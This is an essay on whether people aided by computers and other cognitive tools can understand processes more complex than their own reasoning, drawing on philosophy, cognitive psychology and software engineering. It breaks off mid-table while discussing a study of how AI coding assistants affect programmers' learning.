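# Can a person with computers comprehend processes more complex than their own reasoning?

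## What would it mean to comprehend a process more complex than one's own reasoning?

Philosophers have long asked whether some things are permanently beyond human understanding, and computers have changed the question. A person with a computer can store, search and calculate far more than a brain can alone. It is less clear whether that person can comprehend a process more complex than their own reasoning, or can only start it and read the result. A process here is anything that happens in steps, such as a calculation, a proof, the operation of a machine or a line of thought.

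Two British physicists disagree about whether parts of reality may be beyond human understanding. Martin Rees, then the Astronomer Royal, said in an interview for Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010) that there was no particular reason why brains that evolved for life on the African savannah should be able to understand the deepest levels of reality. Some of it might be beyond human brains, he said, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, replied in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory, as pencil and paper have long done. In his view, supposing that humans have some further incapacity amounts to supposing that the world has no explanation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch made the same claim about artificial minds, writing that human brains can think whatever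 those minds can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise.

### Too many steps, or missing concepts

The phrase "more complex than one's own reasoning" covers two different situations. In the first, a process has more steps or parts than a mind can get through. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, give the example of the earth's climate, which no scientist could model with an unaided brain. Scientists rely on mathematical models and computers for most of the work. A patient person could do any single step of a climate model's arithmetic but lacks the time and memory to do them all, and a tool can supply both. Deutsch thinks that one computer can outdo another only in speed and memory. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have computers with more of both than ours, but that those computers could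 not compute anything that ours cannot.

At other times the mind lacks a concept. A larger notebook would not bring a chimpanzee any closer to quantum theory. Quantum mechanics describes a particle with probability amplitudes, which are complex numbers. The square of an amplitude's size gives the probability of a result, and the relative phases of several amplitudes produce interference. Boudry and colleagues call this concept unique to quantum mechanics. Physicists did not have it until someone thought of it in the twentieth century, and more paper would not have given it to them. Philosophers use the term *cognitive closure* for cases where a mind cannot form the concepts that a true theory would need. Whether human minds are limited in this way anywhere is a separate question.

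A lack of time is easy to confuse with a lack of concepts. Suppose someone who only knows how to add wants to multiply 47 by 38. They can write down 47 thirty-eight times and add up the column, which is slow. If they understood place value, they would need only two short rows. They seem to lack time, but a concept would help them just as much. A fast machine can also hide the missing concept, because it adds the thirty-eight numbers so quickly that nobody notices a better method is needed.

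Rees has both shortages in mind. The chimpanzee in his example lacks concepts, but Rees (2010), in *In the beginning*, also wrote that the mathematics of space and time may be too hard for physicists, and that efforts to understand very complex systems, especially brains, will be the first to reach a limit.

### Four grades of comprehension

"Comprehend" is no less ambiguous, and the same multiplication can bring out four things that it might mean.

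*Running* a process means carrying out its steps. To multiply 47 by 38, a child who has learned long multiplication by rote multiplies 47 by 8 and writes 376, multiplies 47 by 3 and writes 141 one place further to the left, then adds the rows to get 1,786. The child may do this correctly and have no idea why the second row is shifted.

*Checking* is confirming a claim that someone has stated. For example, an old test called casting out nines can be used to check that 47 × 38 = 1,786. A person adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. Both 47 and 38 give 11 and then 2, and multiplying those results gives 4. The digits of 1,786 add up to 22 and then to 4, so the answer passes. The test works because ten leaves a remainder of one when divided by nine, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. A person can apply the test without knowing this. The test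 is not conclusive, since 1,768, which has the last two digits swapped, also passes.

*Explaining* a process means knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, so that one can say what a change would do. In long multiplication, for example, the 3 in 38 stands for three tens, so 47 × 38 is 47 × 30 plus 47 × 8, and the second row is shifted left because it counts tens. Someone who knows this can say that replacing 38 with 48 adds 470 to the answer. They can also tell from a pupil's answer of 517 that the pupil forgot to shift the row.

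*Grasping* means holding that explanation in mind all at once. An adult can see at a glance that three rows of four dots make twelve and that turning the picture on its side doesn't change the total, but hardly anyone grasps 47 × 38 this way.

These grades are a working distinction for this question and don't match any standard scheme in philosophy. They also don't form a strict order, because a person can meet one without meeting another. A teacher can check a pupil's answer without doing the multiplication, and a mathematician who can explain the method well would probably make a mistake using it on two fifty-digit numbers.

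*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the better performer seems to understand less. Two imaginary programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of the test questions right. The other uses Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. Scientists who equate understanding with test scores will prefer the table, while those who care about what is inside the program will prefer the formula, because only the formula represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues leave that disagreement open. But the formula is more useful for explaining, because one can work out from it that doubling the time quadruples the distance, even for times that nobody has observed.

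Rees and Deutsch disagree about explaining a process rather than running it. In *What are the limits of human understanding*, Rees accepts that any process is in principle computable, but adds that computing something differs from having an insightful comprehension of it. In his answer to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement* (2014), he imagined a hypercomputer that could solve the equations for every atom in a breaking wave or a tropical forest, and denied that this would give the enlightenment people really seek. Deutsch also wants more than computation, and reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge.

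### What philosophers mean by understanding

Explaining is also the grade closest to what philosophers usually call understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Stephen Grimm's account, which starts from maps of dependence, with points for variables and arrows from each variable to the ones it affects. Understanding requires more than agreeing that such a map is accurate, because one must also be able to anticipate which other values will change, and which won't, when one of them does. A car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine has this ability.

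Alison Hills illustrates *cognitive control* with a moral example. A person may accept, on someone's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but barely understand how the reason supports the conclusion. That person cannot draw new conclusions from the connection. Someone who reads a result off a screen is often in the same position. They know the result is true, and may even know the stated reason, but cannot reason further from it.

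Some philosophers find nothing remarkable in these abilities. Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial" because scientists show them whenever they test one explanation against another. He and his opponents disagree about whether understanding differs in kind from ordinary knowledge, but the dispute matters little here because both sides accept that a person who understands has these abilities.

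Henk de Regt warns that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. Grasping therefore has to mean holding a correct explanation in mind, whether or not it feels satisfying, because wrong explanations can feel satisfying too.

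The word "grasping" can mislead here, since many philosophers use it for something nearer to explaining. Strevens (2024) writes in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that a person must grasp a correct explanation as well as possess it. On his account, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. He does not mean that they must take in the whole explanation at a glance.

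Boudry and colleagues distinguish *representational access* from *imaginative understanding*, which roughly corresponds to the difference between explaining something and grasping it. Representational access is the ability to develop an accurate scientific description of some part of the world, and imaginative understanding is the immediate, intuitive comprehension of such a description. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges and can describe its projections into three dimensions, but it is doubtful whether they can picture it the way everyone pictures a cube.

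The match with the four grades is not exact. Boudry and colleagues write that a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, whereas an expert often knows what sort of answer to expect before calculating. They treat the expert's skill as a gain in imaginative understanding. But the skill counts as explaining if the test is being able to say what a change would do, and an expert may have much of it without ever forming a complete intuitive picture of a quantum state.

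### The person and the tools

A *cognitive artifact* is a human-made object or system that holds, displays or operates on information for a thinker. The child who multiplies on paper uses two, the sheet and the decimal numerals. Diagrams and computers are also cognitive artifacts. They can take over some grades of comprehension more readily than others. A calculator can do all of the running and much of the checking. A diagram helps with explaining because it keeps the parts in view while a person reasons about them. Grasping, by definition, has to happen in somebody's head.

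It therefore matters which system we are asking about. Chen and colleagues distinguish a system on its own from the same system with resources it can consult. For humans, they ask whether graduates "with access to a pencil and paper" understand first-order logic. A person with computers is a system with such resources. But if the pair "comprehends" only because the machine finds the answer and the person reads it, Rees has already conceded that much.

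The gap between being able to run a program and being able to explain it is unusually wide for *neural networks*, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence. A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number (a *weight*), adds the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes on the result. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over a great many examples, until the outputs are close to what the makers want. Large networks have billions of weights. A schoolchild could do any one of the multiplications, and an engineer can print out every weight, but neither ability is enough to explain why the network gives the answers it does. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, has asked whether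 technologies will carry people past the limits of their understanding or make understanding irrelevant.

### Can a brain understand a brain?

There is an old worry that no brain could ever understand a brain. Rees suggests something similar in *In the beginning*, where he says that perhaps complex aggregates of atoms, whether brains or machines, can never understand everything about themselves. In *What are the limits of human understanding*, he wonders whether any universe complicated enough to have produced us must therefore be too complicated for us to understand.

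Rees does not spell out the reasoning, but it presumably runs as follows. To understand a system is to have a model of it in one's head, with a part for each part of the system. The model must leave room in the brain for whatever does the understanding, so it has fewer parts than the brain. A model of the whole brain must therefore leave something out. If this argument works, it rules out much more than self-knowledge, since nothing could understand anything as complex as itself.

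An explanation doesn't need a part for each part of the process it explains, so that step of the argument fails. The account of place value takes a few sentences, and it covers every long multiplication anyone could write down, including those with more digits than a brain has neurons. Newton's formula takes one line, while the table of observed falls needs an entry for each new case. A street map of Manhattan is useful because it shows the streets and leaves out nearly everything else.

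Rees gives a good reason for dropping this step. If solving the equations for every atom in a forest would bring no enlightenment, then neither would a part-by-part copy of a brain, and people who cannot have such a copy are not missing what they need to understand the brain. A finite thing can produce a full description of itself without understanding anything. For example, programmers have long written short programs that print their own complete text by using one stretch of it twice, as instructions and as data, and nobody would say these programs understand themselves.

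A brain is also far more complex than the reasoning that goes on in it, and the worry treats the two as the same thing. A train of thought has perhaps a few dozen steps, while the brain that produces it has tens of billions of neurons. Nearly everything people manage to explain, from engines to epidemics, is more complex than the reasoning they use to explain it.

Part of the worry remains. If "everything" means the state of every cell at every moment, Rees is surely right that nobody will hold it all in their head. The more serious difficulty is that people can find an explanation shorter than the thing it explains only if one exists. Long multiplication has one, but neuroscientists have yet to find out whether the brain does at the level of detail people care about, and comparing sizes gives no reason to expect either answer.

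## How do people understand things too large to hold in mind?

An explanation can be much shorter than the process it explains, but a person still has to think it through, and people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They hold these in *working memory*, which they also use to remember a telephone number while dialing it or a carried digit while adding. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan, who reviewed a wide range of experiments in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), thinks it is three to five, and that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device.

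People can often repeat longer lists than that. In a later article, *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan says that how much someone can repeat depends on the task, while the central store stays at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Some psychologists don't accept that there is such a store and, as Cowan acknowledges, think that the same rules may govern memory over seconds and over years.

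### Four variables at a time

Seeing how four things affect one another is harder than remembering them separately, but an explanation requires it. Graeme Halford and colleagues measured this ability in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. If fertiliser raises the yield of wheat on sandy soil but hardly at all on clay, fertiliser and soil have a two-way interaction. If the soils differ in this way only in wet years, rainfall makes it a three-way interaction. If that pattern holds for one variety of wheat but not another, it is a four-way interaction. When each variable has two values, a graph of a four-way interaction needs 16 bars, and a five-way interaction needs 32.

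Halford and colleagues showed 30 academics sets of bar graphs beside incomplete descriptions and asked them to complete the descriptions to match the graphs. The researchers chose this task because people have to consider all the variables together, so they cannot easily break it into smaller tasks. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants said things like "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems.

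Halford concluded that people could not understand a five-dimensional world, but his experiment tested only something close to grasping. People can explain things they cannot grasp, as mathematicians do with the tesseract, if they can take them a few pieces at a time.

### Chunks

People can get around the limit by making each item bigger. Miller distinguished *bits*, which measure information, from *chunks*, which are groups that memory treats as single units. Few people could repeat the digits 101100111010 after hearing them once. Someone who has learned to read each group of three as a number from 0 to 7 hears 101, 100, 111 and 010, and remembers 5472. Miller called this *recoding*. The person remembers only four chunks, but each carries three bits.

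Chase and Simon (1973) compared a chess master, an advanced player and a beginner. In one task, the player looked at a position for five seconds at a time and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Masters are much better at this than weaker players when the position comes from a real game, but they did no better when the same number of pieces were placed at random, which suggests that their advantage is not a better memory in general. Novices could replace about eight pieces from a real game, but on random boards players of every strength managed only three or four.

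Chess masters remember positions better than novices because they see familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, where novices see separate pieces. Across many experiments, strong players also have a small advantage on random boards. This fits the explanation, because a random board will sometimes contain a familiar group by chance.

Chunking has two drawbacks. A chess player needs years to learn the patterns, which are useless outside chess. Chunking also hides the parts of each chunk. A driver deciding when to brake can think of speed as one quantity, although it is distance divided by time. But to work out how much earlier to leave if the route is ten miles longer, the driver has to think about distance and time separately again, and now has two things to keep in mind.

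### Overrating one's own explanations

A person can also have a chunk without ever having learned what is inside it. Most people can use a zip and have a word for it, and this can feel like knowing how it works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this feeling experimentally in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

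People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how things worked, and Keil (2003) reports that they were greatly surprised at their own ignorance. They overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

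One probable reason people overestimate their understanding is that the question "How does this work?" has two meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker, who asks the question because they want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. People who can use a device may answer the easier question of how to operate it and conclude that they could explain its mechanism.

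In three studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people who had tried to explain a zip also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Failing at one explanation may make people more modest in general, whereas psychologists had assumed that people lower their ratings because they discover particular gaps in what they know about zips. The size of the drop in ratings is therefore not a good measure of how much someone is missing about a particular device. The missing steps in the written explanations are better evidence.

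An explanation can leave things out without giving an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because a complete one would require knowledge of every variable and condition involved. A plumber who knows nothing about the chemistry of rubber can still explain why a tap drips, and would be mistaken only in believing that the explanation covered the chemistry.

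### One level at a time

People deal with systems that are too large for them by stopping at a chosen depth. *Hierarchical abstraction* means describing a system in levels, so that a person can use each level without the details of the one below. For example, a washing machine has a water valve, a heater, a motor that turns the drum, a pump that empties it, and a controller that switches the other four on and off. Someone who knows this much can explain how the machine washes clothes. If the water stays in the drum, they can open the pump and learn about its parts without knowing how the heater works.

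This is possible only if the heater has little to do with the fault in the pump. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who later ran the chess experiments, worked out when such shortcuts are safe. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has its own temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

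Someone studying the first few hours can treat each room almost in isolation. Someone studying the following days needs only one thermometer per room, because a room now affects its neighbours only through its overall temperature. Simon called systems like this *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Over a short time each part behaves almost independently, and over a long time it depends on the others only in aggregate. An explanation of one level can therefore leave out nearly all the detail of the level below and still be correct.

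Such systems are extremely rare among all those that can be described mathematically, but Simon thought they were common in nature and explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit in his hands when interrupted. Simon estimated that, with a one per cent chance of a call at each part, Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Counting every part fitted, including those that fall off again, gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio nearer 2,000. Simon thought that complex things in nature form similarly, by combining smaller things that are already stable,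 although he warned that the assumptions behind his numbers were not particularly realistic.

Explanations arranged in levels let someone with a small working memory learn about any part of a very large system. Suppose that each part of a system can be explained by five smaller parts. After 13 levels there are 5¹³ parts, or about 1.2 billion. To learn about any one of them, a person starts at the top and reads 13 explanations, none of which mentions more than five parts. Someone who could manage only four parts at a time would need only two more levels to cover a similar number, about 1.1 billion.

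Although a person can read about any given part of the system, nobody could read about every part. The system has 1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5¹² explanations, or about 305 million, and reading one a minute without sleeping would take about 580 years.

The total is much smaller if parts repeat. With no more than 20 kinds of parts at each level, 260 explanations would cover the whole system, and a person could read them in under four and a half hours. Simon observed that hierarchic systems usually consist of a few kinds of parts in many arrangements. The variety of proteins, for example, comes from 20 amino acids.

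### When the parts do not come apart

The 13 steps are enough only if the reader can ignore four of the five branches at every level. Simon's example of a safe shows what happens when that isn't possible. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, a thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 50 tries each, or 500 altogether. If the lock works properly, the thief can't tell whether any dial is right until all ten are, and has to try about 50 billion billion combinations.

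Simon saw that this might limit human understanding. If important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchic, he wrote, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. He did not try to settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it seems hierarchic because they fail to notice the rest. This makes the success of science weaker evidence that the method works in general, since the systems scientists have explained are the ones where it works. *The Flatland Fallacy* raises a similar concern about psychology, suggesting that researchers settle for explanations with few variables partly because of the limits of their own minds and partly because a simple account feels complete.

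A system can also be nearly decomposable most of the time but not always. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak mentions a square-root function for microprocessors that in some cases gave answers wrong by a factor of about ten. A programmer using it would have explained the program by saying that it takes a square root at a certain point. This explanation is right for most inputs, and it gives the programmer no reason to look at the level below, where the fault is. Halford worried that people coordinating firefighting, with too many variables to consider, might fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves out some important features, and make the wrong decision.

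### A program the size of a mind

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used both problems, interaction and size, to argue that people could never properly know the program of a human mind. He assumed for the sake of argument that such a program exists, and estimated its length. He allowed 100,000 entries each for words and concepts, general knowledge, and goals. For personal memories, he supposed that people sleep dreamlessly for a third of their lives, learn something new every waking minute and forget nine tenths of what they learn, which leaves over two million memories after 70 years. Patterns for sight, the other senses and movement add 600,000. The total is about three million items, and Cherniak worked with a range of one to ten million. The brain seems to have room for even ten million, since a fifth of the connections in the cortex would provide about a million for each item, enough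 to store 60 pages of text.

He expected the program to be long, but his main point is that it would also be full of connections, because almost any belief can bear on any other. Someone who hears that the trains are on strike may change their mind about tomorrow's meeting, the traffic, and whether to lend a neighbour the car. An error in one part of the program could therefore spread to almost any other part.

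Cherniak also expected the program to depend on shortcuts, because fully checking even a small set of beliefs would take too long. A computer would have to examine about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ combinations of true and false to test whether 138 independent statements are consistent by trying every combination. Even if it examined each one in the time light takes to cross a proton, the test would take longer than the age of the universe.

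Because the mind's program uses shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers, an inspector would have to check whether it was wrong rarely enough in the situations that matter. Nobody has a list of those situations, because they depend on everything that people want and do. Cherniak concluded that the program would be "practically unknowable", though it could be completely understood in principle.

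About two thirds of the three million items in his estimate are personal memories. A person who knew how the mind stores and uses memories would not have to study those two million one by one. The argument from connections is stronger, because a person who knows how one memory works still doesn't know which others it will affect.

Cherniak conceded that people should be able to learn the overall plan of the mind's program and manage smaller parts of it that separate cleanly. He did not claim that every very large program is unmanageable, and he allowed that a simpler program, built quite differently from a human mind, might be just as intelligent. He gives good reason to doubt that anyone will fully check a program as large as the mind's, but weaker reason to doubt that anyone will explain how it works.

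### What engineering teams understand

Cherniak compared the mind's program with the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for a shield against nuclear missiles. The software's designers expected up to ten million lines of code, and he thought the mind's program would be at least 100 times as large. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 because he believed nobody could make even the smaller program trustworthy. Studies of the time found about one error in every 100 statements even after proper testing. At that rate, ten million lines would contain some 100,000 errors.

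Yet programmers have since built and maintained larger systems. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 30 million lines. Computer hardware shows even more clearly that size is not the whole difficulty. A computer needs at least one memory location for each symbol of the program it runs, so by a count of parts the machine is more complex than the program. But hardware rarely fails. Cherniak argues that this is because a disk consists of many similar elements that hardly affect one another, so an engineer can test a sample and trust the rest. In a program, the number of ways to get from one state to another grows explosively with the program's length.

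Teams that maintain large software systems understand them to different degrees for different purposes. They leave running the system to the computer. They can check it only in part, by testing selected cases, because there are far too many paths through the program to try them all. They explain it in pieces. An engineer can usually say how one component works and what the components connected to it need from it, and a few people can explain how the main components fit together. Each of these explanations may be small enough to grasp, but nobody grasps the entire system at once.

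How well a team can explain the whole system from its pieces depends on how well they can predict the effect of a change. They often can when the change is inside one component. But Cherniak also reports that corrections to a program tend to contain significantly more errors than the original code, which would not happen if engineers could always predict what a change would do. A team can therefore keep a very large system working for years while being able to explain only most of what it does.

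## What do pencils, notations and computers add to human thought?

Engineers who maintain a large program do most of their thinking with documents, diagrams and test results in front of them. In *Cognitive Artifacts* (1991), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that such tools enlarge the mind only when seen from the outside. In this *system view*, an observer who looks at the person, the tool and the task together sees someone who can do more than before. The *personal view* is that of the person using the tool, who finds that they now have a different task.

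Norman's example was a checklist like the ones pilots use. Someone watching would say that it improves the pilot's memory, but it also changes the pilot's task from remembering the items to remembering to consult the list, reading each item and acting on it. Somebody also had to write the list, perhaps months earlier in an office.

### One multiplication in two notations

Numerals change a task in the same way. In *The Power of Representation*, Norman asks readers to imagine multiplying CCCVI by CCXXXVIII, and then to try the same numbers as 306 × 238. With Hindu-Arabic digits, long multiplication gives the rows 2,448, 9,180 and 61,200, which add up to 72,828. This takes nine single-digit multiplications, from a table that children learn by heart, and some adding.

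Someone working directly with the Roman numerals would have to multiply each of the five symbols in the first number by each of the nine in the second, which makes 45 products. For example, C times X is M, and V times V is XXV. C times C is ten thousand, which is written as ten Ms because the seven ordinary symbols stop at a thousand. After combining and simplifying all the symbols, the person would have an answer that began with 72 Ms.

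Adding the same two numbers is easier in Roman numerals. One combines the symbols, sorts them, and exchanges five Is for a V or two Vs for an X. Norman thinks arithmetic was easier for Roman children than for modern ones until they had to multiply or divide. But according to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, nobody did arithmetic with the numerals. Romans calculated by moving counters on a board, using multiplication methods much like modern ones, and wrote the result in numerals. Hindu-Arabic digits can be used both to calculate and to record the result.

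To multiply two three-digit numbers with a pencil, a child only has to recall nine single-digit products, write the digits in the right columns and add them up. The columns record place value, so the child can follow the procedure without being able to explain it.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins takes a similar view of memory. In *Cog Artifacts*, he agrees with Michael Cole and Peg Griffin that it is not quite correct to say that writing something down amplifies a person's memory. Someone who writes down a telephone number and reads it an hour later has used a different set of skills than recalling it unaided would require.

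### How tools change the work

The simplest use of a pencil is to store an intermediate result. Graham Hitch (1978) found that people doing sums in their heads were more likely to forget a partial result the longer they had to keep it before writing it down. Paper removes this source of error and frees working memory for the next step, though the person still has to know what that step is.

A good layout can also show a relation that people would otherwise have to work out. Norman describes a game in which two players take turns to claim digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Suppose one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3 and is about to move. The second player must take the 6, but this is hard to see until someone arranges the digits in a square:

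| 4 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, and the first player is about to complete a diagonal. People can see a line at a glance, but Norman points out that a computer would find the arithmetic version easier. The best form for a problem therefore depends on who or what has to solve it.

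In *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon compared solving a problem from a list of sentences with solving it from a diagram. One of their problems concerns two weights that hang from a set of ropes and pulleys. The list and the diagram contain the same information, but a solver with the list has to search it again for each new fact about a rope, while a solver with the diagram finds the next fact beside the last one.

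The saving can matter outside the laboratory. Norman describes an 81-year-old man who left hospital after a mild stroke with a list of six medicines and had trouble remembering which to take and which he had already taken. The list gave the doses for each medicine in turn, which suited the doctor. The psychologist Ruth Day arranged the medicines and times of day in a grid, and people in her experiments interpreted the grid more accurately than the list.

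Designers can go further and build the rules of a task into the objects. Jiajie Zhang and Norman (1994) tested this with versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving objects of different sizes between three places. A player may move only one object at a time, only the largest object in its place, and only to a place where it will be the largest. With oranges on plates, players have to remember all three rules because nothing physically prevents them from breaking any. With doughnuts on pegs, only the top doughnut, which is the largest, will come off. With stacked cups full of coffee, only the top cup can be moved, and putting a small cup on a larger one spills the coffee. People were slowest and made the most errors with the oranges, and did best with the cups. They could solve the coffee puzzle without being able to state two of its rules.

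People also act to find things out. In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall from the top of the screen and players turn them to fit the gaps below. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio (1994) noticed that players often turned a shape more than they needed to. Choosing the button and turning the shape 90 degrees takes about three tenths of a second, whereas imagining the turn takes about a second, so it is quicker to turn the shape and look. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves *epistemic actions* because players make them to get information. Changing one figure in a spreadsheet to see what happens to the total is also an epistemic action.

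Finally, a group can divide a calculation among its members and their instruments. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins described how this works on the bridge of a US Navy ship. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and called in their bearings, another sailor wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. The plotter could get the speed from two positions three minutes apart. The distance between them in hundreds of yards is roughly the speed in knots, so a ship that has gone 1,500 yards is doing about 15 knots. The plotter doesn't have to convert yards to nautical miles or minutes to hours, because the two conversions cancel out over a three-minute interval.

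When the ship's gyrocompass failed, each bearing needed extra corrections. The crew gradually settled on an efficient way to share the added arithmetic. Hutchins found that no one had planned it, so no member of the crew had worked out the whole procedure.

These tools differ in how much they help people explain things. A diagram lets people see what a change would do, and an epistemic action lets them try the change. The coffee cups and the three-minute rule mainly help people get the right answer, and they can help even someone who doesn't know why they work.

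### Does the person understand, or the person and the machine together?

Some philosophers think that a tool can be part of its user's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory does in Inga's. They find his case convincing because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the entry because he had once accepted it. They are less sure that the last of these features is necessary.

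Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that being connected to a thinking process is different from being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a calculation, but the pencil does no thinking. They also argued that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas thoughts need no such agreement. Human memory also has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as keeping the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

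In Hutchins's approach, a shopping list lets the shopper use different skills but doesn't change their memory, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. *The Extracted Mind* (Loock, 2024) proposes that thinking normally stays inside the person, but that advanced tools may extract some skills from it.

The dispute affects what it means to say that a person with a computer understands the weather. If the computer is part of the person's mind, the claim is about the person. Otherwise, it is about the person and the machine together, and the person may understand very little.

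But the extended-mind thesis gives less support to the first reading than it seems to, because a forecaster's computer is much less like a memory than Otto's notebook is. Otto once knew everything in his notebook and can find any of it in a moment. A weather model works through billions of numbers that nobody has ever seen, let alone accepted, and the forecaster could look through only a few of them.

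Otto's notebook also stores a fact, and knowing a fact takes less than understanding a process. Whichever side is right about where the mind ends, we can test the forecaster's understanding by asking how a warmer sea would change tomorrow's rain, and why. A forecaster who can give a rough answer before running the model understands something about the weather, while one who has to run it for every such question is relying on it as an instrument.

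### What remains when the tool is gone

David Krakauer sorts tools by what their users can do without them. In an essay for Nautilus, he calls the abacus a *complementary* cognitive artifact, because expert users can calculate on an abacus they imagine. He calls tools *competitive* if they leave users with no such ability. John Danaher, who finds Krakauer's terms somewhat imprecise, gives the example of a pocket calculator in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A person with a calculator can work out 1,237 × 456 almost at once, but probably can't without it, because the calculator doesn't show its method.

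*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) defines a tool as complementary if its user gains competence that lasts after the tool is gone, and as competitive if the user grows more dependent on it with use. For example, people who have used a map keep some knowledge of the area, while studies link satellite navigation, which works out the route and gives directions, with poorer spatial memory.

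Whether a tool competes with a skill depends on the user and the skill as well as on the tool. Someone who understands place value may get slower at arithmetic after years with a calculator, but can still say that 1,237 × 457 must be 1,237 more than 1,237 × 456. The calculator has competed with their ability to carry out the process, but not with their ability to explain it.

Taking a tool away also tests what the user has learned, which may differ from what they understood while using it. A mathematician who cannot follow her own proof without paper still understands it when the paper is in front of her. Krakauer's test is most useful when it isn't clear whether the explanation came from the person or the tool.

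### Trials of AI assistants

AI assistants are a good test of the division, because a user can have one do the whole job or ask it to explain how the job works. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions if asked. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

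The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. This is about 15 per cent of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin report 17 per cent. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one trial in a hundred. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why Anthropic study finds*, the averages were about 23 minutes with it and 25 without. It did help people finish, since four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it completed both.

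The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. These questions come closest to explaining, because the programmer has to say why a program fails and how to fix it. The programmers without the assistant met more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants and sorted those with the assistant by how they had used it:

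| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
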